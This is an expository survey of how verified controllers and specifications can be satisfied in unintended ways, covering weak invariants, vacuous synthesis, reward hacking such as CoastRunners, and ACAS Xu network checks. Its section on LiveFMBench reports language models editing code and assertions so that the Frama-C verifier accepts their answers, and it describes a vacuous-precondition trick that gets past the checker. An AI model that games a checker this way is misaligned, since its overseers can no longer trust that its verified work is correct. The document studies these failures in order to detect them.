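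The fault is much worse at higher speeds. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and checks ten times a second, with $A = 2$ and $B = 5$, the faulty test lets it accelerate as long as 2.01 metres remain. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 19 metres per second.

The checks for empty models and irrelevant parts do not catch this. The model has infinitely many complete runs, and replacing $p \le S$ by "false" makes the proof fail, as it should. The runs that matter are missing only from some states, and the faulty controller steers the car into those states. Selvaraj and colleagues call such a controller "exploiting" and the environment that accommodates it "friendly". Synthesised controllers can break assumptions in a similar way.

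### An invariant that is too weak

Selvaraj and colleagues proved the exploiting controller safe using the requirement itself, $p \le S$, as the invariant. This invariant would have failed for a fixed obstacle, but in this model the environment chooses $S$ again in every round and always leaves room to brake. If the safety controller passes the request, the car cannot cover the gap in this round, and if it brakes, the car has room to stop, so $p \le S$ holds at the end of the round in both cases.

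This argument never uses the assumption that $p \le S$ held at the start of the round. An invariant is supposed to link each round to the next by requiring the controller to leave the car in a state from which it can stay safe. Here step 1 corrects any bad state left by the previous round. The invariant is too weak because it includes states, such as a gap of 0.1 metres at 1.8 metres per second, in which no controller could prevent a collision if the obstacle did not move.

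The invariant has to exclude these states, and Selvaraj and colleagues turn this into a condition that a prover can check. The engineer first lists the moves that must always be open to the environment. For stationary obstacles and those that move away, the list contains every move from $S$ to a new position $S^+$ with $S \le S^+$. The condition is then, for all values of the variables,

$$\textit{invariant}(p, v, S) \wedge S \le S^+ \;\rightarrow\; \langle\textit{env}\rangle\,(S = S^+)$$

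Angle brackets mean "some run", where square brackets mean "every run". In words: whenever the invariant holds, the model has a run in which the obstacle makes the listed move. With $p \le S$ as the invariant the condition is false, and the state with the 0.1-metre gap is a counterexample. With the stronger invariant

$$v^2 \le 2B(S - p)$$

which means that the car can still stop, it is true. If there is room to stop before $S$, there is also room to stop before anything farther away.

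Their first theorem states that if an invariant meets this condition and every round preserves it, the controller cannot be an exploiting one. Take any state in which the invariant holds and any move on the list. By the condition, some run of the environment makes that move. Every run of a complete round preserves the invariant, including those in which the environment makes this move. The controller and the car therefore preserve the invariant against every listed move, without relying on the environment to make a convenient one.

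With the stronger invariant, the proof of the faulty controller breaks down, because the car goes from a state where it can stop to one where it can't. The corrected safety controller passes a request only if

$$S - p \;\ge\; v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2B}$$

The new term is the braking distance at the highest speed the car could reach during the round. Quesel and colleagues derive this rule in their tutorial. In the example, the right-hand side is $0 + 1 + 4/6$, or about 1.67 metres. The gap is only 1 metre, so the safety controller refuses the request and the car stays where it is.

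A simpler repair is for the modeller to let the environment do nothing, so that the logic always keeps a run in which the obstacle stays put. Selvaraj and colleagues describe such default cases as good practice, and show that adding one is roughly equivalent to putting "no change" on the list of moves. In a complicated model, however, the right default may be more complicated than "do nothing", and the modeller may get it wrong. If that happens, the condition on the invariant makes the proof fail.

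A runtime monitor helps less here. The monitors described for the wet road would detect that the real obstacle had not moved when the model required it to, but by then the car would be 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 metres per second, so the fallback would come too late.

### A controller that is never needed

The other faulty controller uses the same defective test, but its proof succeeds because of the extra assumption that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would take the car farther in one round than its current braking distance, $v^2/(2B)$. Selvaraj and colleagues present this assumption as a design requirement on the nominal controller.

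At 20 metres per second this restriction is very mild, because the car covers about 2 metres in a tenth of a second and its braking distance is 40 metres. But together with step 1 it makes the safety controller unnecessary. The obstacle is always at least one braking distance away, and the car never travels more than one braking distance per round, so $p \le S$ holds whatever the safety controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues call such a controller "unchallenged".

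The assumption prevents the car from ever moving. The model starts the car at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the nominal controller can't request any acceleration that would get it moving. Proving that at least one safe run exists wouldn't reveal this, since a car that stands still for a round counts as a safe run.

What does reveal it is to delete the safety controller from the model and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it gave no information about the safety controller. This is the coverage check in its crudest form, with an entire component as the part to disable. To exclude the problem, one proves the opposite, that without the safety controller some run breaks the invariant:

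$$\exists\ \text{a state with}\quad \textit{invariant} \,\wedge\, \langle\textit{env};\,\textit{aux};\,\textit{plant}\rangle\,\neg\,\textit{invariant}$$

where *aux* is the nominal controller. For large models this is hard to prove in one piece, and a failed attempt doesn't show which component is to blame. The second theorem of Selvaraj and colleagues splits it up. It is enough to find a state from which the environment and the nominal controller together produce a dangerous request, and in which the car's motion does not then happen to restore the invariant. A request counts as dangerous if the car could no longer stop after carrying it out for a full round.

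Selvaraj and colleagues tried the faulty and the corrected controllers with both invariants, with and without the extra conditions:

| Safety controller | Invariant | Extra condition | Proof succeeds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | $p \le S$ | none | yes | the obstacle moves out of the way |
| Exploiting | $p \le S$ | obstacle may stay | no | invariant too weak |
| Exploiting | car can still stop | obstacle may stay | no | controller breaks the invariant |
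| Unchallenged | $p \le S$ | none | yes | the assumptions suffice |
| Unchallenged | $p \le S$ | controller is needed | no | invariant holds without it |
| Corrected | $p \le S$ | none | yes | |
| Corrected | $p \le S$ | both | no | invariant too weak |
| Corrected | car can still stop | both | yes | |

Without extra conditions, the prover accepts all three controllers, so its verdict does not separate the good one from the bad ones. With the conditions and the weak invariant, it rejects even the corrected controller. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the engineer needs a better invariant. As the third row shows, the controller itself is suspect if it cannot preserve an invariant that meets the conditions and nobody can find another that it can.

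Selvaraj and colleagues also applied both theorems to a model of the European Train Control System that André Platzer and Jan-David Quesel had verified in 2009. In that system, a radio centre gives each train permission to travel up to a certain point and may later change that permission. The model passed both checks. The researchers call this unsurprising, because Platzer and Quesel had built their invariant from the states in which the train can still be controlled. The evidence is therefore two faults that Selvaraj and colleagues planted themselves and one sound model from elsewhere. This shows that a careful proof can go wrong in these ways and that the checks detect it when it does, but not how many published proofs have the same defect.

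### Where a strong enough invariant comes from

An automated search for the invariant that accepts any condition that makes the proof succeed may well return $p \le S$, which is easy to find and is the requirement itself. Carlo Furia and Bertrand Meyer had warned that invariants inferred only from a program can be self-fulfilling, and advised taking the requirement into account. Selvaraj and colleagues reply that doing so may not be enough for models like theirs.

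They suggest looking to control engineering, where a "control invariant set" is a set of states that some choice of control can always keep the system inside. The largest such set contains every state from which a controller could still keep the system safe. For the braking car, it is given by $v^2 \le 2B(S - p)$, the same invariant that met their condition. Formulas for the largest set already exist for some other simple kinds of motion, so an engineer could calculate a candidate invariant instead of guessing one. The controller still needs a proof, because the set guarantees only that a safe choice exists, and a bad controller may not make it.

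More recent work in the same logic develops this connection. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) constructs an invariant from a robust control invariant set, which allows for disturbances. The invariant requires that the system stay safe for the rest of the current control period, and that a safe control input exist when the period ends. The exploiting controller checks the equivalent of the first condition but not the second. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) focuses on proving that a proposed set is control invariant under the plant's equations of motion, which it treats as the most crucial step in verifying such a loop.

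### Mistakes that pass every check

If the engineer who measures $p$ from the centre of the car uses the corrected safety controller, the design passes every check, but the front bumper still hits the obstacle. Every part of the requirement is relevant, the obstacle may stay where it is, the invariant is as strong as it should be, and the proof fails without the safety controller. Disabling the brakes violates the requirement, so the brakes are covered.

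A coverage tool could discover the error only by changing the length of the car, which the model does not include. It would also miss a requirement that allows eight seconds to stop when the customer wanted five. Both numbers make sense and affect the verdict, and nothing in the formula indicates which one the customer meant. These checks compare the parts of a formal description with one another, so they can find a part that has no effect or that cancels another part, but they can miss a wrong requirement that fits the rest of the description.

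The same limit applies to a false assumption. On the wet road, the proof still passes every check, because each check takes the braking rate from the model.

The conditions of Selvaraj and colleagues also depend on a specification, because someone has to list the moves that must stay open to the environment. Their list covers obstacles that stay put or move away, but not a cyclist riding towards the car. The logic may therefore discard the runs in which the cyclist gets too close, and the condition gives no warning. If an engineer adds approaching obstacles to the list, the condition will fail and expose the problem, but the engineer has to think of such obstacles first.

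The check that the safety controller is needed is even weaker, because it passes if there is just one state in which the controller has to intervene. The car may be unable to reach that state from its initial state, and the assumptions may still make the controller unnecessary in every other state.

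## Controllers that satisfy a specification in unintended ways

Selvaraj and colleagues designed their specification-exploiting controller by hand to show what a prover would accept. A program that searches for controllers can find similar ones on its own, because it counts any controller that meets the specification as a solution.

Synthesis is one such search. The result needs no separate proof, but as Wiltsche (2018) remarks in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, this approach "shifts the validation effort to the specification". Usually the tool looks for a controller that makes

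$$\textit{assumptions} \rightarrow \textit{requirements}$$

true however the environment behaves. (Papers on synthesis call the requirements "guarantees".) This formula is also true when the assumptions are false, so a controller can succeed by making them fail.

### The robot in the corridor

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a storeroom to an office through a narrow corridor. It cannot pass anybody who stands there, although people keep out once it has entered. If somebody stood in the corridor forever, no controller could deliver anything. The engineer therefore assumes that the corridor is clear infinitely often, and requires that parcels arrive infinitely often:

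$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{clear} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$$

The combination $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}$ means that after every moment there is a later one at which the condition holds.

The engineer wants a controller that waits for the corridor to clear, crosses it, delivers the parcel and goes back for the next one. But a controller that drives into the corridor and parks there also satisfies the formula. The corridor is then never clear again, so the left side of the implication is false and the whole formula is true, even though no parcel ever arrives.

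In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare a controller that satisfies its specification by violating the assumptions to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one. The specification is an implication, so it rules out only the case in which the assumptions hold and the requirements fail. The other three cases all satisfy it equally, so a synthesis tool has no reason to prefer a robot that delivers parcels over one that makes the assumptions fail.

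In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) tested the synthesis tool slugs on a maze of six cells in two rows of three, where only the middle column connects the rows. The controlled robot had to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumed that a second robot, which was part of the environment and stood in the way, would visit the other two corners infinitely often. Both robots could have done this by taking turns in the middle column. Instead, the controller from slugs waited for the second robot to move to the upper row, then drove to the lower left corner and stayed there forever. If the second robot didn't set off at once, the controller parked in the middle column. Either way, the second robot could no longer visit both of its corners, so the assumption failed and the specification was satisfied. The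 paper reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers of this kind.

The vacuity check for finished systems detects the robot that blocks the corridor. The formula still holds when the engineer replaces "delivered" with "false", which shows that the delivery requirement has no effect. The check works only if the robot blocks the corridor in every run. A robot that delivers parcels properly in some runs and blocks the corridor in others passes, because the changed formula is false in the runs where it delivers.

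### A stricter reading of the implication

Synthesis from arbitrary LTL formulas takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form, GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states. In a GR(1) specification, the assumptions and the requirements each consist of an initial condition, rules for single steps (such as "the robot moves at most one cell at a time"), and goals to reach infinitely often.

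GR(1) tools commonly read the implication more strictly than ordinary logic does. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) spell out the strict version in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*. Write $\theta$ for an initial condition, $\rho$ for the step rules and $J$ for a goal, with $e$ marking the environment's part and $s$ the controller's. The controller has to satisfy three formulas together:

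$$\theta^e \rightarrow \theta^s$$

$$\theta^e \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,(\mathbf{H}\rho^e \rightarrow \rho^s)$$

$$(\theta^e \wedge \mathbf{G}\rho^e) \rightarrow \Bigl(\bigwedge_i \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,J^e_i \rightarrow \bigwedge_j \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,J^s_j\Bigr)$$

The new operator $\mathbf{H}$ means "so far". The middle formula requires the controller to follow its step rules as long as the environment has followed its own. The controller can no longer satisfy the specification by breaking a rule first and then forcing the environment to break one.

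Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difference with a device that must grant each request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that none is repeated before it is granted. Under the ordinary reading, the device can satisfy the specification by never granting anything. After the first request the environment must wait for a grant, so requests stop coming and an assumption fails. The strict reading rules this out, because the device breaks a step rule while the environment has kept all of its own. But if the device only has to grant each request *eventually*, it breaks no rule at any particular step, so it can again satisfy the specification by never granting anything.

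The robot in the corridor also escapes its requirement because "infinitely often" has no deadline. Adding deadlines does not help much. Suppose the engineer requires a parcel every ten minutes and assumes that the corridor clears at least once a minute. If the robot parks, the assumption fails after one minute. By the time the first parcel is due, nine minutes later, the strict reading no longer requires anything. The engineer can't set the parcel deadline earlier than the corridor deadline, because the robot can't guarantee a delivery before the corridor is assumed to clear.

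### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues add a condition that they call non-conflictingness. Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have a way to reach its goals infinitely often while the controller carries on as designed. Let $L$ be the set of infinite runs that the controller allows, $A$ the set of runs in which the environment reaches its goals infinitely often, and $\text{pfx}$ the set of all finite beginnings of runs. The condition is

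$$\text{pfx}(L) = \text{pfx}(L \cap A)$$

The parked robot fails it because, once the robot has parked, the corridor is never clear in any run that this controller allows. The events up to that point are therefore not the beginning of any run in $A$.

No LTL formula can replace this condition, because LTL formulas describe single runs and the condition depends on which alternatives remain open at each point. Majumdar and colleagues therefore needed a new algorithm. The usual one for GR(1) has three nested loops, each of which repeats a calculation on sets of states until the sets stop changing. The new one has four, but its running time also grows as $n^2$, because the time for $d$ nested loops on $n$ states grows as $n^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$. On the maze, the new algorithm finds the polite solution.

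With this condition, the engineer may learn that no acceptable controller exists. If the robot has nowhere to wait except the corridor, the old algorithm returns a controller and the new one returns none, which is the more useful answer. The condition still allows some obstructive behavior. A robot could park in the corridor and leave only when somebody presses its emergency button. This satisfies the condition because people could press the button infinitely often, so the environment always has a way to succeed.

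Bloem and colleagues had compared the earlier alternatives by four goals. A controller should meet its requirements when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying when it cannot force success, and let the environment fulfil its assumptions or help it to. The second goal matters because once an assumption is broken, the controller meets the specification whatever it does. In their hypothetical example, a flight control system works on the assumption that fewer than 100 aircraft arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the controller may stop serving all of them and still meet the specification.

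| Approach | What it adds | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of GR(1) | the controller keeps its step rules until the environment breaks one | blocking still defeats goals without a deadline |
| Assumption compatibility | the environment must be able to fulfil the assumptions whatever the controller does | excludes many reasonable assumptions |
| Robust synthesis | small violations of the assumptions lead only to small violations of the requirements | somebody must define "small"; the tool plans only for the worst case |
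| Best-effort strategies | the controller never uses a strategy if another is at least as good everywhere and sometimes better | efficient methods exist only for some kinds of requirement |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | each component works with every version of the other that meets its own specification | may find no solution even where two fixed components could cooperate |
| Rational synthesis | the other components pursue known goals of their own | no guarantee if they change their behaviour |

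None of the approaches in their comparison meets all four goals. Assumption compatibility is the easiest to apply, because a tool can check it by swapping the roles of controller and environment. The check would flag the assumption about the corridor, since people cannot clear the corridor if the robot stays in it. It would also reject the maze, which has a good solution, because the second robot needs some cooperation to reach its corners.

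Circular assumptions between components cause a related problem. A communication protocol may require each robot to keep its side only if the other does. Wiltsche points out that a naive version of this rule lets the robots do anything if neither keeps its side at the start.

### Doing nothing

A controller can also meet a specification in an unintended way by doing nothing, without affecting whether the assumptions hold. A safety requirement, in the technical sense, forbids certain events, and many plants cause no forbidden event if the controller leaves them alone. A parked car never passes the obstacle, and a robot that stays in the storeroom never bumps into anyone. If the specification contains only safety requirements, doing nothing is a correct solution for these plants, and probably the smallest one. Other plants need active control to meet their safety requirements. An aircraft in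 flight cannot stand still, and an insulin pump that never delivers insulin will let the patient's glucose rise above the limit.

The usual fix is to also require progress. The requirement $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$ excludes the robot that stays in the storeroom, but a robot that delivers one parcel a year still satisfies it. A deadline can exclude that robot too, but the deadline can only be as tight as the assumptions about people in the corridor allow.

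Another option is to assign each event a penalty and have the tool minimise the total. Bloem and colleagues use this to discourage a device from making unrequested grants. Listing every situation in which the device should not grant would also work, but would be tedious and error-prone. They caution that finding a measure of desirability "is never an easy task", and doubt that a single number can express how desirable a system is. The penalties also become part of the specification, so someone has to validate them.

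### Tools that change the specification

A first draft of a specification is often impossible to meet, usually because the engineer has left out an assumption. Some tools change such a specification until a controller exists that meets it.

*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) describes a tool that adds assumptions to a specification. If no controller can meet the specification, the environment has a counter-strategy, a way of behaving that defeats every controller. The tool computes a counter-strategy and looks for simple facts that are true of all its runs, such as "the clear signal eventually goes on". The negation of such a fact, "the clear signal is never on", is an assumption that rules out the counter-strategy. The tool adds this assumption and repeats the process if a counter-strategy remains. It discards assumptions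 that contradict the existing ones, because contradictory assumptions would make the specification trivial to satisfy.

That safeguard is not enough. One of the examples that Alur and colleagues use is a device that receives requests and a clear signal. It must eventually grant every request, and it must issue valid grants infinitely often, but no grant is valid while the clear signal is on. The environment can defeat every controller by leaving the signal on forever. One of the tool's suggestions is to assume both of the following:

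$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\textit{request} \vee \neg\textit{clear}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}\,(\textit{request} \vee \neg\textit{clear})$$

The left formula keeps the clear signal off during requests, and the right formula keeps it off at all other times. Each looks harmless, but together they mean that the signal is never on. They don't contradict anything, and a controller now exists. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that such an assumption may not match the design intent. Another suggestion in the same list still allows the signal during some requests.

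Alur and colleagues also tested the tool on a specification for a computer bus, after removing the sensible assumption that the device at the other end is ready infinitely often. The tool recovered this assumption after analysing a single counter-strategy with five states. But it also suggested assuming that one of the components never requests the bus after the first step, which makes it easy for the controller to allocate the bus. In both examples the tool presented the bad suggestions next to better ones, and Alur and colleagues leave the choice to the user. If the tool runs automatically, it returns the first assumption that works.

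In their lift example, the lift may go up only if somebody has pressed a button, and the designer then adds the requirement that it visit every floor infinitely often. The lift can't do this if nobody presses anything. The tool suggests assuming that somebody presses a button infinitely often, which Alur and colleagues find reasonable. The designer might prefer to let an empty lift move on its own, but the tool only adds assumptions, so it cannot suggest dropping a requirement.

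Georgescu and colleagues take the opposite approach and work on controllers already in use. When the environment does something that the assumptions exclude, their tool weakens the assumptions to allow it. If no controller can then meet the requirements, the tool weakens those too. The new specification must allow the observed behaviour and be achievable, and its assumptions must be weaker and its requirements no stronger than before. The researchers note that replacing every assumption and requirement with "true" meets all these conditions, so the difficulty is choosing among the possible specifications.

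An earlier tool by Buckworth and colleagues weakened a specification more than necessary in a simple case. The specification was for an arbiter, a device that gives two components access to a shared bus. The arbiter must eventually grant each component's requests, never grant both at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. The specification assumed that the bus is never locked. When this assumption was violated, the tool deleted both the assumption and the requirement to grant nothing while the bus is locked. A controller built from the new specification may therefore grant access to a locked bus. Deleting the requirement was unnecessary, because a controller can meet all the original requirements by waiting, as long as the bus is unlocked infinitely often.

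The new tool ranks solutions first by how strong they keep the requirements, then by how little they change the assumptions. In five small case studies, it preserved every requirement, while a simpler method that deletes whole formulas lost requirements in three, including the arbiter. However, the tool went through 3,762 achievable specifications and 809 unachievable ones before selecting one for the controller of a mine pump, so Georgescu and colleagues consider it too slow to use while a system is running.

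The results show that careful weakening can save requirements that a cruder tool discards, but they don't establish that the new assumptions are true. For example, observing a locked bus once is evidence that people lock it, but not that they always unlock it again.

### Rewards made from temporal logic

Reinforcement learning is another way to search for a controller. A program tries a controller in simulation, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. To train a controller on a temporal-logic requirement, engineers have to turn the formula into rewards.

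They usually begin with an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads the events of a run one by one. Some of its states count as accepting. Such automata can describe every LTL formula and more, and the properties they describe are called omega-regular. For $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$, the automaton enters its accepting state whenever a parcel arrives, and the requirement holds if this happens infinitely often. The obvious reward is therefore 1 for each parcel delivered.

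This reward can favour the wrong controller. Suppose one route to the office takes a single step, but the robot falls down the stairs and breaks on 1 per cent of trips. Another route takes ten steps and is perfectly safe. A robot that keeps taking the short route will eventually break, so its probability of delivering forever is 0, compared with 1 on the long route.

Training programs usually discount later rewards, for example by 5 per cent per step. The short route then earns

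$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (0.95 \cdot 0.99)^n = \frac{0.9405}{0.0595} \approx 15.8$$

while the long route earns

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 0.95^{10n} = \frac{0.599}{0.401} \approx 1.5$$

Training therefore favours the robot that is certain to violate the requirement. With a discount of only 0.1 per cent per step, the totals are about 90 and 99, and training favours the safe route. But the right discount depends on how often the robot falls, which the engineer may not know before training.

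Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an earlier translation, which used a type of automaton named after Michael Rabin, could also lead training to a controller that does not maximise the probability of meeting the requirement. In their own translation, each visit to an accepting state ends the simulation with a small probability $q$ and pays a reward of 1 if it does. Nothing else pays. The safe route then has the value 1, because the robot keeps delivering until the simulation ends. The short route has the value

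$$\frac{0.99\,q}{1 - 0.99\,(1-q)}$$

which is about 0.5 for $q = 0.01$.

The method is correct only if $q$ is small enough. Suppose the long route begins with a single 10 per cent risk of breaking down, so its value is 0.9. With $q = 0.5$, the short route is worth 0.98, and training selects the wrong route again. With $q = 0.01$, it selects the right one, but the robot has to deliver 100 parcels on average before it receives any reward, which makes learning slow.

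The robot on the stairs is a calculated example, but training on a count of events has also gone wrong in practice. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course. The program steered its boat in circles through a lagoon, hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Although this reward did not come from a logical formula, a reward of 1 for each accepting state has the same weakness when a frequent event stands in for the real aim.

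### Robustness scores and learned certificates

A reward can also come from an STL formula, which gives each run a robustness score. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if the run violates it. For $p \le S$, the score at one moment is $S - p$. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Training that maximises the robustness score of $\mathbf{G}(p \le S)$ maximises the car's smallest distance to the obstacle. A car that stays parked 100 metres away scores 100, while a car that drives up to the obstacle and stops one metre short scores 1. Both satisfy the requirement, so a yes-or-no check ranks them equally, but training on the robustness score favours the parked car.

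Optimisation programs also work badly with maxima and minima, because these depend on a single moment of the run. Engineers often replace the largest of $n$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by a smooth approximation:

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{k x_i}$$

This approximation is always at least as large as the true maximum, so a run that violates the formula can get a positive score. For example, suppose the car must slow down to at most 0.1 metres per second at some point within eight seconds, and its speed is measured ten times a second. A car that keeps moving at 0.5 metres per second scores −0.4 at each of the 80 measurements. With $k = 10$, the approximation adds $\ln(80)/10$, or about 0.44, so the total is roughly 0.04, which is positive even though the car never slows down. A larger $k$ reduces the error but makes the optimisation harder again. This mistake is easy to detect by computing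 the exact score of the finished run.

Learned safety certificates can be misleading in a different way. Engineers can train a neural network to act as a barrier certificate and then use a verifier to prove that it meets three conditions. The function must be positive in every unsafe state, decrease wherever it equals zero, and be zero or negative in every initial state. A function that equals 1 everywhere meets the first two conditions, the second because it never equals zero, but it certifies no state as safe. Only the third condition rules it out, and it no longer does so if the engineers also let the training program choose the initial states.

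A less extreme certificate can also cover too little. For a car that brakes slightly harder than 5 metres per second squared, the expression $p + v^2/10 - S$ certifies a speed of 20 metres per second as long as at least 40 metres remain. The verifier also accepts $p + v^2 - S$, which is equally valid for the moving car but requires 400 metres at the same speed. A proof about a learned certificate is therefore informative only when the size of the region it covers is also known. These examples follow from the definition and do not come from trained networks, but they explain why training must favour larger regions.

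### Language models and the proof checker

Language models now write many of the annotations that verifiers need, and they too search for output that a checker will accept. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured one consequence of this, using ordinary C programs rather than controllers. Each of the 630 programs contained an assertion, such as "every element of this array is zero". The model had to return the program with the loop invariants and other annotations that the verifier Frama-C needed to prove the assertion. Because the model returned the whole program, it could also change the code or the assertion.

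Xu and colleagues therefore checked each answer in two ways. They compared the structure of the returned code with that of the original, and they checked that every original assertion was still there. Excluding the altered answers lowered the success rate by about a fifth on average. The following figures are averages for a single attempt, where "reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers:

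| Models | Programs | Accepted by Frama-C | Accepted and unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | older | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| With reasoning | older | 38.1% | 30.8% |
| Without reasoning | from 2025 | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| With reasoning | from 2025 | 12.4% | 10.2% |

Llama 3.3's success rate fell the most. On the programs from 2025 it dropped from 3.6 to 0.25 per cent, so nearly all its apparent successes came from altered programs. When reasoning models had 32 attempts at each of the older programs, their rate fell only from 87.5 to 84.0 per cent, so they could usually find a proper solution with enough tries.

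Not every altered answer is an attempt to get round the verifier. In one example, a model replaced a global variable with a macro constant. This did not affect the proof and probably came from patterns in the model's training data. The drop of a fifth is therefore an upper limit on how often the models gained by changing the requirement.

Xu and colleagues describe one case as cheating. The original assertion was that every element of an array is zero. The model's version allowed the value 1 at every position $i$ for which $i/65{,}536$, rounded down, is greater than 250, and Frama-C accepted it. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the quotient is never greater than 1 and the two assertions agree on every element. The model had not proved anything false, but it had removed the step that made the original hard to prove, which was to show that the exception never applies. If the array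 were large enough for the exception to apply, Frama-C could have accepted the edited assertion even when the original was false.

All the models in the experiment have openly available weights, and most date from 2025, so the rates may be quite different for newer ones. For any model, whoever runs the verifier can restore the original code and assertions before the check, so that editing them doesn't help the model pass.

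Even if the original code is restored, the model still writes the annotations. It could give the program's main function a precondition that is never true. Frama-C would then prove every assertion inside that function, because no run satisfies the precondition, and a comparison of code and assertions would not reveal the problem. To detect this, an engineer can add a plainly false assertion and run the verifier again. If Frama-C proves it, the annotations have excluded every run.

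## A computational test case in aircraft collision avoidance

A specification's requirements can also be sensible and true of the controller without ensuring that it achieves its purpose. One well-studied example is a set of neural networks that advise drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. In 2017, researchers proved several open-loop properties of these networks, which concern their individual outputs. In 2022, two other researchers checked the closed-loop requirement that a drone repeatedly following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and found that it can still collide.

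### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to replace TCAS II, the older system on large airliners. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives advice on turning.

Engineers compute this advice in advance. They treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each advisory leads to several possible next situations with given probabilities. Near-collisions and unnecessary alerts carry penalties, and a program computes a score for every advisory in every situation. For ACAS Xu, the resulting table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for computers certified for aircraft. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together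 take up less than 3 megabytes, to approximate the table.

The system takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A separate network handles each of the 45 combinations of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, so each network takes only the other five inputs. Each network has six layers of 50 units, and each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

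Each network scores five advisories: strong left, weak left, clear of conflict, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

### Ten open-loop properties

A network that imitates a table may give different advice from the table, and nobody can test the infinitely many inputs that lie between the table's entries. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a verifier for such networks, which searches for an input that violates a given property. If it finds that none exists, the property holds, apart from a small risk of rounding errors that Katz and colleagues acknowledge. For any fixed choice of which units have positive inputs, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities that a standard method can solve. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$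 such choices. The verifier therefore lets some units violate their rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a unit keeps needing repair.

They checked ten properties. The third applies when "the intruder is directly ahead and is moving towards the ownship" (the aircraft carrying the system). It requires that the clear-of-conflict advisory not have the lowest score, so the network must advise a turn.

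| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder far away and much slower | clear of conflict scores below a fixed limit | 45 | holds for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2 | the same | clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 36 | violated by 35, holds for 1 |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead, oncoming | a turn | 42 | holds |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | a turn | 42 | holds |
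| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | holds |
| 6 | intruder sufficiently far away | clear of conflict | 1 | holds |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | no answer in time |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated |
| 9 | intruder near, previous advisory weak right | strong left | 1 | holds |
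| 10 | intruder far away | clear of conflict | 1 | holds |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault because the network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

They judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, by contrast. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may keep turning even though the intruder is far away. If this is acceptable, the property was stricter than intended. The judgement is plausible, but someone had to make it after the verifier reported 35 failures.

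Property 2 is still used as a benchmark. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reverses the original definition by counting the output as unsafe when clear of conflict has the *lowest* score. The lowest score marks the best advisory, so a network that met this version would have to order turns because of a slow aircraft more than ten miles away. The slip may affect only the paper's wording, but a verifier would check the inverted property as easily as the original.

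### Why the properties do not add up to safety

Property 3 sounds as if it were about avoiding a head-on collision, but its numbers tell a different story. It applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and nearly straight ahead, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The two approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or faster. They are therefore within 500 feet of each other, the horizontal limit for a near-collision, after at most

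$$\frac{1800 - 500}{1940} \approx 0.67 \text{ seconds}$$

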